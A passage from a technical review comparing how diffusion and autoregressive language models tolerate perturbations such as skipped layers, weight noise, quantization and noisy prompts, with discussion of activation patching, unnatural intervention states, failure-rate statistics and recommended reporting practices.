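The difference in depth can't explain the result, because Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and LLaDA has 32, so four layers are 14% of Qwen2.5 and six are 19% of LLaDA. With six layers removed, LLaDA also kept 97% of its score on harder maths problems, and 93% and 83% on two programming tests. Small differences mean little, because LLaDA's GSM8K score rose to 104% of the original with seven layers removed and fell to 94% with eight.

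The score of 0.62 for the full Qwen2.5 is suspiciously low. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.6% for the same model, while its figures for LLaDA and Dream are close to those in the table. Something in the set-up probably lowered Qwen2.5's score, and it may also have exaggerated the effect of skipping layers.

Removing the same number of layers is also a smaller perturbation in LLaDA than in Qwen2.5. In LLaDA's early layers the similarity is above 0.95, so each layer turns the hidden state by less than 18 degrees. Qwen2.5 has no such stretch of layers. LLaDA can clearly do without some layers, but this doesn't show that its remaining layers are better at correcting an error of a given size. Even in LLaDA, the choice of layers matters. Skipping six at random left 77% of the GSM8K score but only 36% of the score on one of the programming tests.

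A high cosine similarity can be misleading too, because one very large entry can dominate it. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) found that one entry of LLaDA's hidden states is extremely large for every token throughout the first half of the network. Suppose this entry is 10 and the rest of the vector has a length of 2. If a layer kept the entry but replaced the rest with a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the cosine similarity would be 100/104, or 0.96. When Conzelmann and colleagues left this entry out of the calculation, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, though still more alike than those of Llama 3.1 8B.

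They also set the entry to zero while the model was running. On a small set of GSM8K problems, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 83% to zero, and it answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest entry from Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. So a model that is hardly affected by the removal of six layers can be extremely sensitive to a change in a single entry.

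### Training history or attention direction?

Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens, and then trained as a diffusion model on another 0.6 trillion, about 3% of the total. It uses bidirectional attention when it runs, as LLaDA does, but the similarities between its layers look almost the same as Qwen2.5's, and its scores also collapse when layers are missing. This suggests that running with bidirectional attention is not enough to make a model tolerate missing layers as LLaDA does.

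Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust, because base Dream kept more of its score than Qwen2.5 when four or more layers were removed. But they compared base Dream with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. The instruction-tuned Dream kept a smaller share of its score than Qwen2.5 on all four tests when four layers were removed, so diffusion training does not reliably produce this robustness.

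Dream shows that bidirectional attention isn't sufficient, though it may still contribute. LLaDA had both bidirectional attention and the diffusion objective from the start, so either could have shaped its layers. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one autoregressive and one diffusion. The diffusion model's early layers were more similar to each other than the autoregressive model's (0.88 compared with 0.82), and its late layers were less similar (0.79 compared with 0.83). The diffusion model also lost less performance when its weights were rounded or removed.

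They attribute these differences to the training objective. The experiment rules out data and size as causes, but the diffusion model also had bidirectional attention, so the differences could come from the objective, the attention, or both. A third model, trained with causal attention to fill in masked tokens, could help separate the two effects.

Dream did behave like LLaDA when models were kept from attending to attention sinks, the few tokens that in many models receive far more attention than the rest. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*. With one sink blocked, Llama 3.1's GSM8K score fell from 0.85 to 0.02, while LLaDA's fell from 0.76 to 0.75 and Dream's from 0.82 to 0.79. With ten blocked, Dream still scored 0.75 and LLaDA 0.55.

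Being initialized from an autoregressive model evidently didn't make Dream depend on a single sink as Llama 3.1 does. But Rulli and colleagues didn't test that model, Qwen2.5, so Dream might have inherited its tolerance from it. The intervention may also have been weaker in the diffusion models, because it blocked the tokens that had been sinks in the previous round, and sinks in LLaDA and Dream often move from one round to the next.

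### Noise in the weights

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies chips that do matrix multiplications with analogue circuits. These chips save energy but store the weights imprecisely. One can simulate this by replacing each weight *w* with *w*(1 + σ*z*), where *z* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors then stay the same for every question and every round of generation.

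Noise in the weights disturbs the output of every layer, and its size there is easy to estimate. One entry of a multiplication's output is

*y* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + …

and the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of

σ · √(*w*₁²*h*₁² + *w*₂²*h*₂² + *w*₃²*h*₃² + …)

If the terms of *y* are positive about as often as negative, *y* is typically about as large as the square root, so the relative noise is roughly σ. Weight noise of 0.15 is therefore similar in size to 15% noise in the output of every multiplication, except that the same input always gets the same error.

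Feng and colleagues ran the multiplications in the attention and MLP steps on such chips, with an effective noise of 0.15, and ran everything else on ordinary hardware. For the smaller models, they measured the loss (lower is better). The diffusion models used 256 rounds.

| Models | Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million parameters | Loss | 3.412 → 3.451 (+1.1%) | 3.465 → 3.494 (+0.8%) |
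| 125 million parameters | Loss | 3.183 → 3.207 (+0.8%) | 3.236 → 3.242 (+0.2%) |
| Llama 3 and LLaDA, 8 billion | GSM8K score | 0.748 → 0.512 (−32%) | 0.702 → 0.628 (−11%) |

The two small pairs matter because their training and test conditions match, unlike those of Llama 3 and LLaDA. The diffusion model did better in both pairs, but all these changes in loss are small.

LLaDA's advantage also depends on the number of rounds:

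| Rounds | LLaDA without noise | LLaDA with noise | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.381 | 0.227 | 40% |
| 128 | 0.642 | 0.503 | 22% |
| 256 | 0.702 | 0.628 | 11% |
| 512 | 0.741 | 0.712 | 4% |

With 64 rounds, LLaDA lost fewer percentage points than Llama 3 did (15 compared with 24) but a larger share of its score, because its score started so low. The 125-million-parameter diffusion model shows the same pattern. Its loss rose by 0.77% with 64 rounds, about as much as the autoregressive model's, and by 1.42% with 32. The extra robustness from doubling the number of rounds takes roughly twice the time and energy.

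### Does delayed commitment explain the difference?

An autoregressive model can't revise a token that the noise has changed, whereas a diffusion model can first fill in the tokens it predicts with high confidence and leave an uncertain position masked until it has generated more of the text. Feng and colleagues think this delay is an important reason why diffusion models are robust.

They first tested a simpler explanation, that errors from different rounds might cancel out because a diffusion model runs many times over the same text. Errors can't cancel this way when they are the same in every round, as they were in the main experiments. If averaging were the cause, drawing new noise for each round should make the model more robust than keeping the same noise throughout, but new noise gave no consistent advantage.

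They then forced the two small diffusion models to commit to a token at a chosen round, keeping the prompt, the weight noise and the total number of rounds the same. Moving the forced commitment from round 0 to round 8 reduced the mismatch in the text afterwards from 0.835 to 0.265 in the 45-million-parameter model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in the other. Early commitments are clearly more harmful, but a late commitment would also do less harm in a model without noise, because less of the text remains to be written. The experiment supports delayed commitment as a cause of the difference between the two kinds of model, but doesn't show how much of that difference it explains.

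Another test measured the model's certainty as the margin between the log-probability of the correct token and that of its best competitor. This margin grew as the researchers revealed more of the correct text. Weight noise lowered it by at most 0.54, much less than the additional context raised it. A drop of 0.54 would be enough to flip the choice between "all" and "the" in the earlier example, where the gap was 0.29, so waiting for more context would prevent some errors. The context has to make sense, though, because random tokens left the 45-million-parameter model with a margin of only 0.02.

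Delayed commitment can't be the whole explanation, because diffusion models are also more robust on some tests that don't require writing. When Conzelmann and colleagues rounded the weights to three bits, LLaDA lost 1.8% on GSM8K while Llama 3.1 lost 64.7%, and LLaDA also overtook Llama 3.1 on the average of six question-answering tests. In such question-answering tests, a model normally rates the answers it is given, so no early mistake can spread. The same objection applies to the small models' losses if Feng and colleagues computed them in the usual way, with correct tokens as the context.

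In a larger simulation by Feng and colleagues, with noise of 0.3, LLaDA and Dream averaged higher scores than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each of the eight tests. The gap was 20 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and 45 on GSM8K. The larger gap on GSM8K would fit the idea that delayed commitment matters most for long answers. But scores on ARC-Challenge also have less room to fall, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right.

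Rounding the weights seems to degrade Dream more than LLaDA. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, rounded the weights of the base versions of both models to three bits. On the four tests used for both models, Dream's average fell by 10% and LLaDA's by about 2%. Dream's training history therefore seems to matter too, although this study didn't include Qwen2.5 or any other autoregressive model.

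Lin and colleagues also rounded LLaDA's activations, which perturbs the hidden states more directly than rounding the weights does. When both weights and activations were rounded to four bits, the instruction-tuned LLaDA's GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 2.7 with one method. It fell only to 77.3 with another method that, like QuaRot, rotates the vectors before rounding them.

### Noise in the input

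Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, added noise to the prompts of two pairs of models. They used nine kinds of noise, such as swapped letters, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, missing words and synonyms. Each kind had three or four strengths, making 32 conditions in total. The table below shows each model's score without noise and its average score with noise. TriviaQA consists of factual questions.

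| Test | LLaDA | Llama 3 | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.545 → 0.323 | 0.220 → 0.144 | 0.400 → 0.267 |
| GSM8K | 0.625 → 0.434 | 0.460 → 0.245 | 0.190 → 0.121 | 0.825 → 0.568 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.860 → 0.643 | 0.840 → 0.542 | 0.815 → 0.649 | 0.900 → 0.720 |

LLaDA lost a smaller share of its score than Llama 3 in 88 to 91% of the conditions, depending on the test. Dream lost a smaller share than Qwen2.5 in only 34 to 47%. Qwen2.5 did significantly better than Dream on this measure on GSM8K, and the two didn't differ significantly on TriviaQA or ARC-Challenge. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to noisy input depends on a model's particular weights rather than on diffusion itself.

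The GSM8K results are weak evidence that diffusion models are less sensitive. Without noise, Dream scored 0.19, compared with 0.80 in the layer-skipping study, and Llama 3 scored 0.46, compared with 0.748 in the weight-noise study. All 32 conditions also use the same noise-free score as their baseline. If that score was too high or too low by chance, every comparison would shift in the same direction, so the tests probably overstate the significance of the results. On TriviaQA, LLaDA lost a smaller share of its score than Llama 3 but still answered far fewer questions correctly with noise.

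ARC-Challenge is the best of the three tests for this purpose, because all four models scored above 0.8 without noise. On average across the conditions, LLaDA lost 25% of its score there and Llama 3 lost 35%, while Dream and Qwen2.5 both lost about 20%. Qwen2.5 was thus more robust than LLaDA, even though it is autoregressive. On the other two tests, LLaDA and Qwen2.5 lost almost the same share. LLaDA's advantage over Llama 3 may therefore be due more to Llama 3's sensitivity than to diffusion.

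A smaller experiment altered only the question, not the instructions. LLaDA kept its advantage over Llama 3, and Dream had a small advantage over Qwen2.5. The Dream comparison used just 50 questions per test, too few for such a small difference to mean much.

### Can a model notice a typo and still fail?

Yadav and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to tell corrupted tokens from clean ones using the models' hidden states. At the best layer, the probes were right 94 to 99% of the time in all four models. The researchers infer that the models encode the corruption but fail to deal with it when they generate the answer, a problem they call a decoding-stage bottleneck. Their abstract presents this as established, but the body of the paper describes the result as correlational.

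The inference is weak because detecting an error is much easier than correcting it. In "What is the of France?", a word is clearly missing, but it could be "capital", "population" or "president". A model's hidden states may show that a word is missing without containing the information needed to answer. Many typos also break a word into unusual tokens, and a probe could recognise these even if the model doesn't understand the problem. The probes also did about equally well in all four models, so their accuracy can't explain why some models are more robust than others.

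It is also unclear where decoding would begin, because the same layers of these models read the prompt and write the answer. To find out where the failure happens, one could replace the hidden states of corrupted tokens with those from the clean prompt, one layer at a time, and see when the right answer returns.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether repairing the prompt beforehand would help, arguing that it shouldn't if the problem lies in decoding. They masked suspicious tokens in the prompt, had the diffusion model fill them in, and then asked for an answer. On GSM8K with typing errors, LLaDA scored 0.495 without repairs and at most 0.500 with them. A version of the repair that used a spell-checker lowered the score to 0.425.

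But a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, for which LLaDA scored 0.625. The test therefore shows that these repairs were poor, and is weak evidence about decoding. One method looked for tokens that LLaDA gave a low probability, but LLaDA often gave corrupted tokens a probability close to one. The spell-checker flagged correct names and mathematical variables. Using the probes to choose which tokens to repair would have been a better test, since they did find the errors.

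### How the results fit together

The three main studies perturb different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Skipping layers tests how much a model depends on each layer. Training determines that dependence, and Dream has kept much of Qwen2.5's structure. Weight noise causes errors during generation, so a model that can postpone difficult tokens has an additional advantage. Noisy input puts the error in the prompt, which a diffusion model never revises.

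| Perturbation | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | Much more tolerant than Qwen2.5 | No clear advantage over Qwen2.5 |
| Blocking one attention sink | Much more tolerant than Llama 3.1 | Tolerant, but no test of Qwen2.5 |
| Noise in the weights | More tolerant than Llama 3, given enough rounds | Ahead of the autoregressive models when averaged with LLaDA |
| Three-bit weights | Much more tolerant than Llama 3.1 | Less tolerant than LLaDA |
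| Errors in the prompt | More tolerant than Llama 3, similar to Qwen2.5 | Similar to Qwen2.5 |
| Zeroing the largest entry | Fails completely, unlike Llama 3.1 | No test |

LLaDA is the only independently trained diffusion model with billions of parameters in these comparisons. Dream is derived from Qwen2.5, and MMaDA, another diffusion model that Rulli and colleagues tested, is derived from LLaDA. Nie and colleagues trained the large LLaDA only once, so its unusually large entry and redundant early layers could partly be accidents of that run. The pairs with 45, 125 and 160 million parameters provide independent support, but the 160-million-parameter diffusion model didn't have the large entry.

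The amount of training could also explain part of LLaDA's robustness. Feng and colleagues doubt this because Llama 3 was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens and was still more fragile, but more training might make a model more fragile. In the rounding experiments by Wu and colleagues, the GPT-2 with large-scale pretraining degraded more than the one trained only on WikiText-103.

iLLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model that Nie, Min and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper, could help to settle this. It was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many as LLaDA. None of the perturbation studies includes it. If iLLaDA tolerated skipped layers and weight noise as well as LLaDA does, a short training run would be a less likely explanation for that tolerance. However, iLLaDA's team and training method overlap with LLaDA's, so it would not be a fully independent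 second case.

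## What can be concluded from a measured sensitivity?

A sensitivity measurement shows how much one output of one model changed under one kind of perturbation. People often also use it to infer which layer causes a failure, how the model will cope with typos, how it works when unperturbed, how rarely it fails, or whether it is more robust than another model. None of these conclusions follows from the measurement alone, and experiments have contradicted several of them.

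### Does the layer that changes most cause the failure?

When a typo makes a model get a problem wrong, the layer where the hidden states differ most from those for the correct text may not be the source of the error. A large difference may lie in directions that have no effect on later layers, and a smaller difference at another layer may be what changes the answer.

Restoring clean states is a more direct test. Researchers call this activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how it works:

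1. Run the model on the clean text, which it gets right, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the altered text, which it gets wrong.
3. Run it on the altered text again, but replace the hidden state at one place with the saved clean one.
4. Measure how much of the original answer returns.

A common score for the last step is

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 logits on the clean text, trails by 1 on the altered text, and leads by 2 after the restoration. The recovery is then (2 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 60%.

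High recovery shows that the restored state is enough to bring back the answer. It doesn't show that this layer did anything important, because the state at layer 20 also contains what the first 19 layers added. A layer can also matter when recovery is low. If the answer depends on two pieces of information and the typo has damaged both, restoring only one won't bring back the answer.

The reverse experiment puts an altered state into a clean run to test whether the model needs the clean state. It can miss components that have a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the damaged component seemed less than a third as important as it was.

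In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared how much errors in the input change each layer's hidden states with how responsible that layer is for the model's wrong answers. They gave five models maths problems with six kinds of error, including typos, scanning errors and homophones. To measure change, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and took one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and altered averages. To measure responsibility, they took problems that the model solved only without the errors, restored one layer at a time and counted how many the model then solved.

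As a check, they restored all the layers at once, which should bring back nearly every answer. It brought back 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 60 to 67% at best in the other three models, so they based their main conclusion on the first two. In those two, restoration tended to help least in the layers that changed most, with a correlation across layers between −0.72 and −0.88.

In Llama-3, the difference between clean and altered states grew with depth, while restoration worked best at layer 1 and beat the control only up to layer 8. Phi-3.5 is more puzzling because Labiosa and colleagues describe its hidden states as changing most in the early layers, where restoration also worked best, so one would expect a positive correlation.

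The correlations are also less certain than they look. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Even if the two measures ranked five independent layers in exactly opposite order, the two-sided *p*-value would be 2/120, or about 0.017, but the paper reports *p* < 0.001.

Restoration may also favour early layers for a mechanical reason. An autoregressive model stores information from every layer for later tokens to attend to. Restoring the prompt's states at layer 2 lets the model recompute almost all of this information from clean states. Restoring them at layer 30 leaves the information from the first 29 layers corrupted, and every token of the answer attends to it. These problems weaken the claim that change and responsibility are opposed, but they don't support the assumption that one can infer responsibility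 from the size of the change.

An engineer can't infer where to put a repair from where restoration works. Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to correct the errors, placing them in about five layers at a time. In the three models with usable results, adapters in the first five layers lowered accuracy on altered problems by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Adapters a little deeper lowered it more, by up to 7.8 points. Only adapters near the end of the network did no harm, and they raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Restoration inserts exactly the right state for one problem, whereas an adapter changes the states for every problem, and those changes affect the input to all later layers.

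A layer can matter to a behaviour even when nothing relevant seems to change there. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Between layers 17 and 26, classifiers trained to recognise French in the hidden states classified the text as English. Yet corrupting the last token's state at any layer prevented the switch. It also damaged the model's other abilities, because everything the model uses to predict the next token must pass through that state. The experiment shows that the signal was there, but not that the last token's state is specific to it.

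### Does tolerance of hidden-state noise carry over to noisy text?

The comparisons in earlier sections give little support to the idea that a model that tolerates typos will also tolerate Gaussian noise, though both change hidden states. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of tolerance across a large set of models. In the earlier comparisons, rounding hurt GPT-2 more than BERT, while altered text hurt BERT more. LLaDA tolerated missing layers far better than Qwen2.5 did, but tolerated errors in the prompt only about as well.

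Chan and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, then measured the loss per token and how much the model's continuation changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on clean text was 3.92.

| Change to the text | Loss, 5% altered | Loss, 50% altered | Changed output, 5% | Changed output, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
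| Random characters | 6.10 | 6.73 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 6.96 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 10.24 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 8.56 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 6.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.93 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

At a 5% rate, changes to characters did much more damage than changes to words or tokens, partly because they affect more words. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error (1 − 0.95⁵).

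At 50%, random tokens gave the highest loss, but random characters still changed the output most. If the loss includes the random tokens themselves, as its definition suggests, some of it doesn't reflect a weakness of the model, because no model could predict those tokens. A model that accounted for half the tokens being random, and predicted the rest as well as GPT-2 predicts clean text, would have a loss of about 8.

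Single characters also matter so much because the tokenizer can break a misspelled word into several unfamiliar pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

That study measured how much noise changed the next-token probabilities of 18 autoregressive models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models responded almost identically to missing words, with a typical spread between them of 2.0%, while the spread for random characters was 4.8%. Among nine sentence-embedding models, the gap was larger, with a spread of 2.2% for missing words and 14.2% for random characters. The spread for random characters was only 5.6% among the embedding models that shared a particular tokenizer.

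A further experiment supports the tokenizer explanation. The researchers gave four models the same additional training. One of the four reads text character by character, so it has no words to break up. With 10% of the characters changed, that model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while the other three kept 49 to 55%. Noise added to hidden states never passes through the tokenizer, so testing with such noise can't measure this part of a model's sensitivity.

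The number of altered tokens only partly explains a measured sensitivity. For the same number of altered tokens, editing a word moved the sentence vector about three times as far as editing characters. Sensitivity also depends on the meaning of what is lost, and a model can't recover a missing word by suppressing noise if the context doesn't indicate what the word was.

A typo also changes the hidden states in a more structured way than Gaussian noise does. It replaces one token's embedding with another's. If the two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, their difference is √2 times as long as either one, about eight times the relative noise size that Khalid and colleagues used for their stories. The change is the same in every run, and if the tokenizer splits the typo into extra tokens, all later tokens shift position. Other tokens attend to the wrong token and take on related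 errors, whereas independent noise partly averages out.

Training data also contains plenty of typos, so models may have learned to correct them. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons and attention heads that become especially active when the input contains typos. Neurons in the early and late layers seem to fix typos using nearby text, while those in the middle layers seem to use the wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model understand text without typos. However, a model could correct typos well without being particularly tolerant of Gaussian noise, which was not part of its training.

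### Does the response show how the model normally works?

Perturbation may create a hidden state that no text would produce, and the model may handle that state in a way it never handles ordinary text. In GPT-2, for example, activation plateaus surrounded real hidden states but not artificial ones with the same mean and covariance.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an experiment can easily produce unnatural states, even from parts of natural ones. Suppose all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common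 methods, including adding the difference between two average states and replacing states with SAE reconstructions.

Such states are harmless if they differ from natural ones only in ways that the rest of the network ignores. But they can also produce the expected answer by the wrong route. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that chooses between classes A and B, with one unit that computes

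*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5.

The network now chooses class A, as an experimenter would hope, but only because of a unit that does not affect its normal choices. An unnatural state can also seem harmless in one context but change the answer in another.

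*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring parts of the network. One added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of important words, at three times the embeddings' standard deviation. The other replaced the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In a test of which MLPs in GPT-2 XL recall facts, the effect of restoring MLPs after adding noise had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak after replacing words.

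Another experiment used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A group of attention heads near the end of the network normally gives Mary's name 58% of its attention and copies it. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, these heads attended to John's name and copied that instead. When noise was added to the representation of the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, giving one 26% and the other 21%. Restoring the original outputs of an earlier group of heads fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after the replacement, but recovered only about half of it after the noise.

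The noise therefore removed the name and also disrupted the mechanism that Zhang and Nanda wanted to study. They call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the replacement gave sharper peaks than the noise did. Their noise was also very large, and much weaker noise would presumably disrupt the mechanism less.

One possible solution is to reject states that are too far from natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an experimenter altered the hidden states. Liu and Chen then made about 1.4 million alterations meant to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she". They switched the added pathways off to determine which successful alterations depended on them.

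Distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine or came through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure of distance by how often it placed a success through a hidden pathway further from natural states than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the "he" or "she" task, two measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means that successes through hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because many pathways pushed towards the expected answer and a small alteration could be enough to trigger them.

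In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard alterations depended heavily on unusual activity in later layers. This is reassuring, but the test doesn't reliably detect every kind of unusual activity. In the models with hidden pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-route successes when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also chose their alterations to produce a particular answer, so the 0.8% figure doesn't apply to random noise.

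Unnatural states are a problem only for some conclusions. To find out whether a model will still work after four-bit rounding or on an imprecise chip, one has to test the states that these produce, even if they are unnatural.

### What does it mean if no failures occur?

None of the 50 stories that Khalid and colleagues generated with residual noise collapsed, in any of their five models. The true collapse rate could still be well above zero. If each story has a probability *f* of collapsing, the chance of seeing no collapse in 50 independent stories is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at 95% confidence:

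*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If a model shows no failures in 50 stories, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Pooling the five models would give 250 stories and a limit of 1.2%, but this limit would apply to their average rate, and one model could have a much higher rate.

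A difference of a few failures is not enough to show that two conditions differ. If one condition has no collapses in 50 stories, the other needs at least six for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05. In Fanar, residual noise led to no collapses and adaptive attention noise led to one, which is no evidence of a difference.

The limit of 5.8% also applies only to the conditions of the test. All the stories came from one prompt, so they are weak evidence about other prompts. If the judge recognises only 80% of collapsed stories, the limit rises to about 7.3%.

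Text length matters even more. If the risk of collapse were the same for every word, a collapse rate of 5.8% for 60-word stories would mean that about 55% of 800-word stories collapse. The risk in this experiment was probably not constant, because the noise faded as each story went on, but a test on short texts can't establish that long ones are safe.

Random trials are unlikely to find the most harmful change. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that raise the loss. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's loss was 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. The attack was also more harmful than random tokens in the other five models they tested.

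### When is one model more robust than another?

Chan and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models with two Qwen2.5 models, and the result depended on almost every choice they made. Each number in the table is the GPT-2 average minus the Qwen2.5 average, so a positive number means GPT-2 did worse. "Added loss" is the loss on altered text minus the loss on clean text.

| Change to the text | Difference in loss | Difference in added loss | Difference in changed output |
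|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters, 5% | +0.64 | +0.05 | +0.043 |
| Random characters, 30% | −0.10 | −0.70 | +0.048 |
| Random tokens, 5% | +0.44 | −0.15 | +0.002 |
| Random tokens, 30% | −0.27 | −0.86 | +0.008 |
| Shuffled tokens, 30% | +0.89 | +0.30 | +0.071 |

With 5% random tokens, GPT-2 had a higher loss than Qwen2.5, but its loss on clean text was already 0.59 higher, so the tokens raised its loss by less. Random characters raised GPT-2's loss slightly more than Qwen2.5's at 5%, but much less at 30%. Qwen2.5 did better on the changed output in both cases.

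Even the added loss isn't a fair comparison. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary about three times as large, so its loss on a random token is higher by about log 3, or 1.1. With 30% of the tokens replaced, this could account for about 0.33 of GPT-2's advantage of 0.86. Chan and colleagues warn that differences in tokenizers and model sizes limit the comparison, and they don't rank the two families.

Clean performance also matters when comparing drops in accuracy. Suppose noise lowers model A's score on a four-choice test from 90% to 72%, and model B's from 50% to 42%. Model B keeps a larger share of its score, 84% compared with 80%. But random guessing would score 25%. If we subtract that from every score, model A keeps 72% and model B keeps 68%, so the ranking reverses. Model A also answers many more questions correctly under noise.

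Where a perturbation is applied can matter more than which model is tested. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes adding noise to one layer at a time while a 40-layer model named pictures. Average accuracy was 20.2% with noise at the first layer and 71.9% with noise at the last. If two models are fragile at different layers, testing only one layer in each could make either model appear more robust, depending on the layers chosen.

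Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the size of the perturbation. A model with a wide activation plateau may hardly respond to small noise and then fail abruptly as the noise grows, while another gets gradually worse from the start. The second model may be more robust to large noise even though it is less robust to small noise, so a comparison should cover several sizes.

Measuring hidden states instead of outputs can also rank models in the wrong order. When Labiosa and colleagues tested three further kinds of typo, the final hidden states of Llama-3-8B changed four to five times as much as those of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 solved 87 to 90% of the problems it had solved without typos, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60 to 72% of its own. This may be partly because the change was measured by cosine similarity, which a few very large entries can dominate.

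The choice of question matters too, since the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could locate noise too weak to disturb their comprehension.

Finally, the scoring can create an apparent difference. Labiosa and colleagues at first found that one adapter raised Phi-3.5's accuracy on altered problems by 7.3 percentage points. They had limited answers to 100 tokens, and their program scored unfinished reasoning as an empty answer, which favoured conditions that produced shorter answers. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

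### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to hidden states | Average tolerance of noise of that size at that place | Tolerance of typos, chosen directions or noise elsewhere |
| Pushing along a chosen direction | That the direction can change the output | Whether the model uses it on ordinary text |
| Comparing hidden states for clean and altered text | Where the states differ | Which difference changes the answer |
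| Restoring a clean state in an altered run | That this state is enough to bring back the answer | Whether other states would also do, and whether a trained repair would work there |
| Putting an altered state into a clean run | Whether the model needs the clean state | How much the state contributes when backups take over |
| Skipping layers or rounding values | Tolerance of that particular damage | A general ability to correct errors |
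| Adding errors to the text | How well the model and its tokenizer together cope with those errors | Tolerance of noise in the hidden states |
| Seeing no failures in *n* random trials | A failure rate below about 3/*n* under those conditions | Rarer failures, other prompts, longer texts and the worst case |

For other researchers to interpret and compare a measured sensitivity, a report of it should include at least:

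- the exact model and tokenizer, and whether anyone trained or fine-tuned the model with the perturbation switched on
- the formula for the perturbation, the layers and tokens it affects, and whether the noise is new at every step
- its size relative to the RMS of the activations at the place where it enters, with results for several sizes
- the score without any perturbation and the score from guessing
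- the effect of a random perturbation of the same size, if the claim is about a particular direction
- one measure of the change in probabilities, such as total variation, as well as any task score or quality rating
- the numbers of prompts, texts per prompt and noise samples, with a confidence interval, or an upper limit if there were no failures
- the maximum length of the generated text, and how the scoring treats unfinished or collapsed answers
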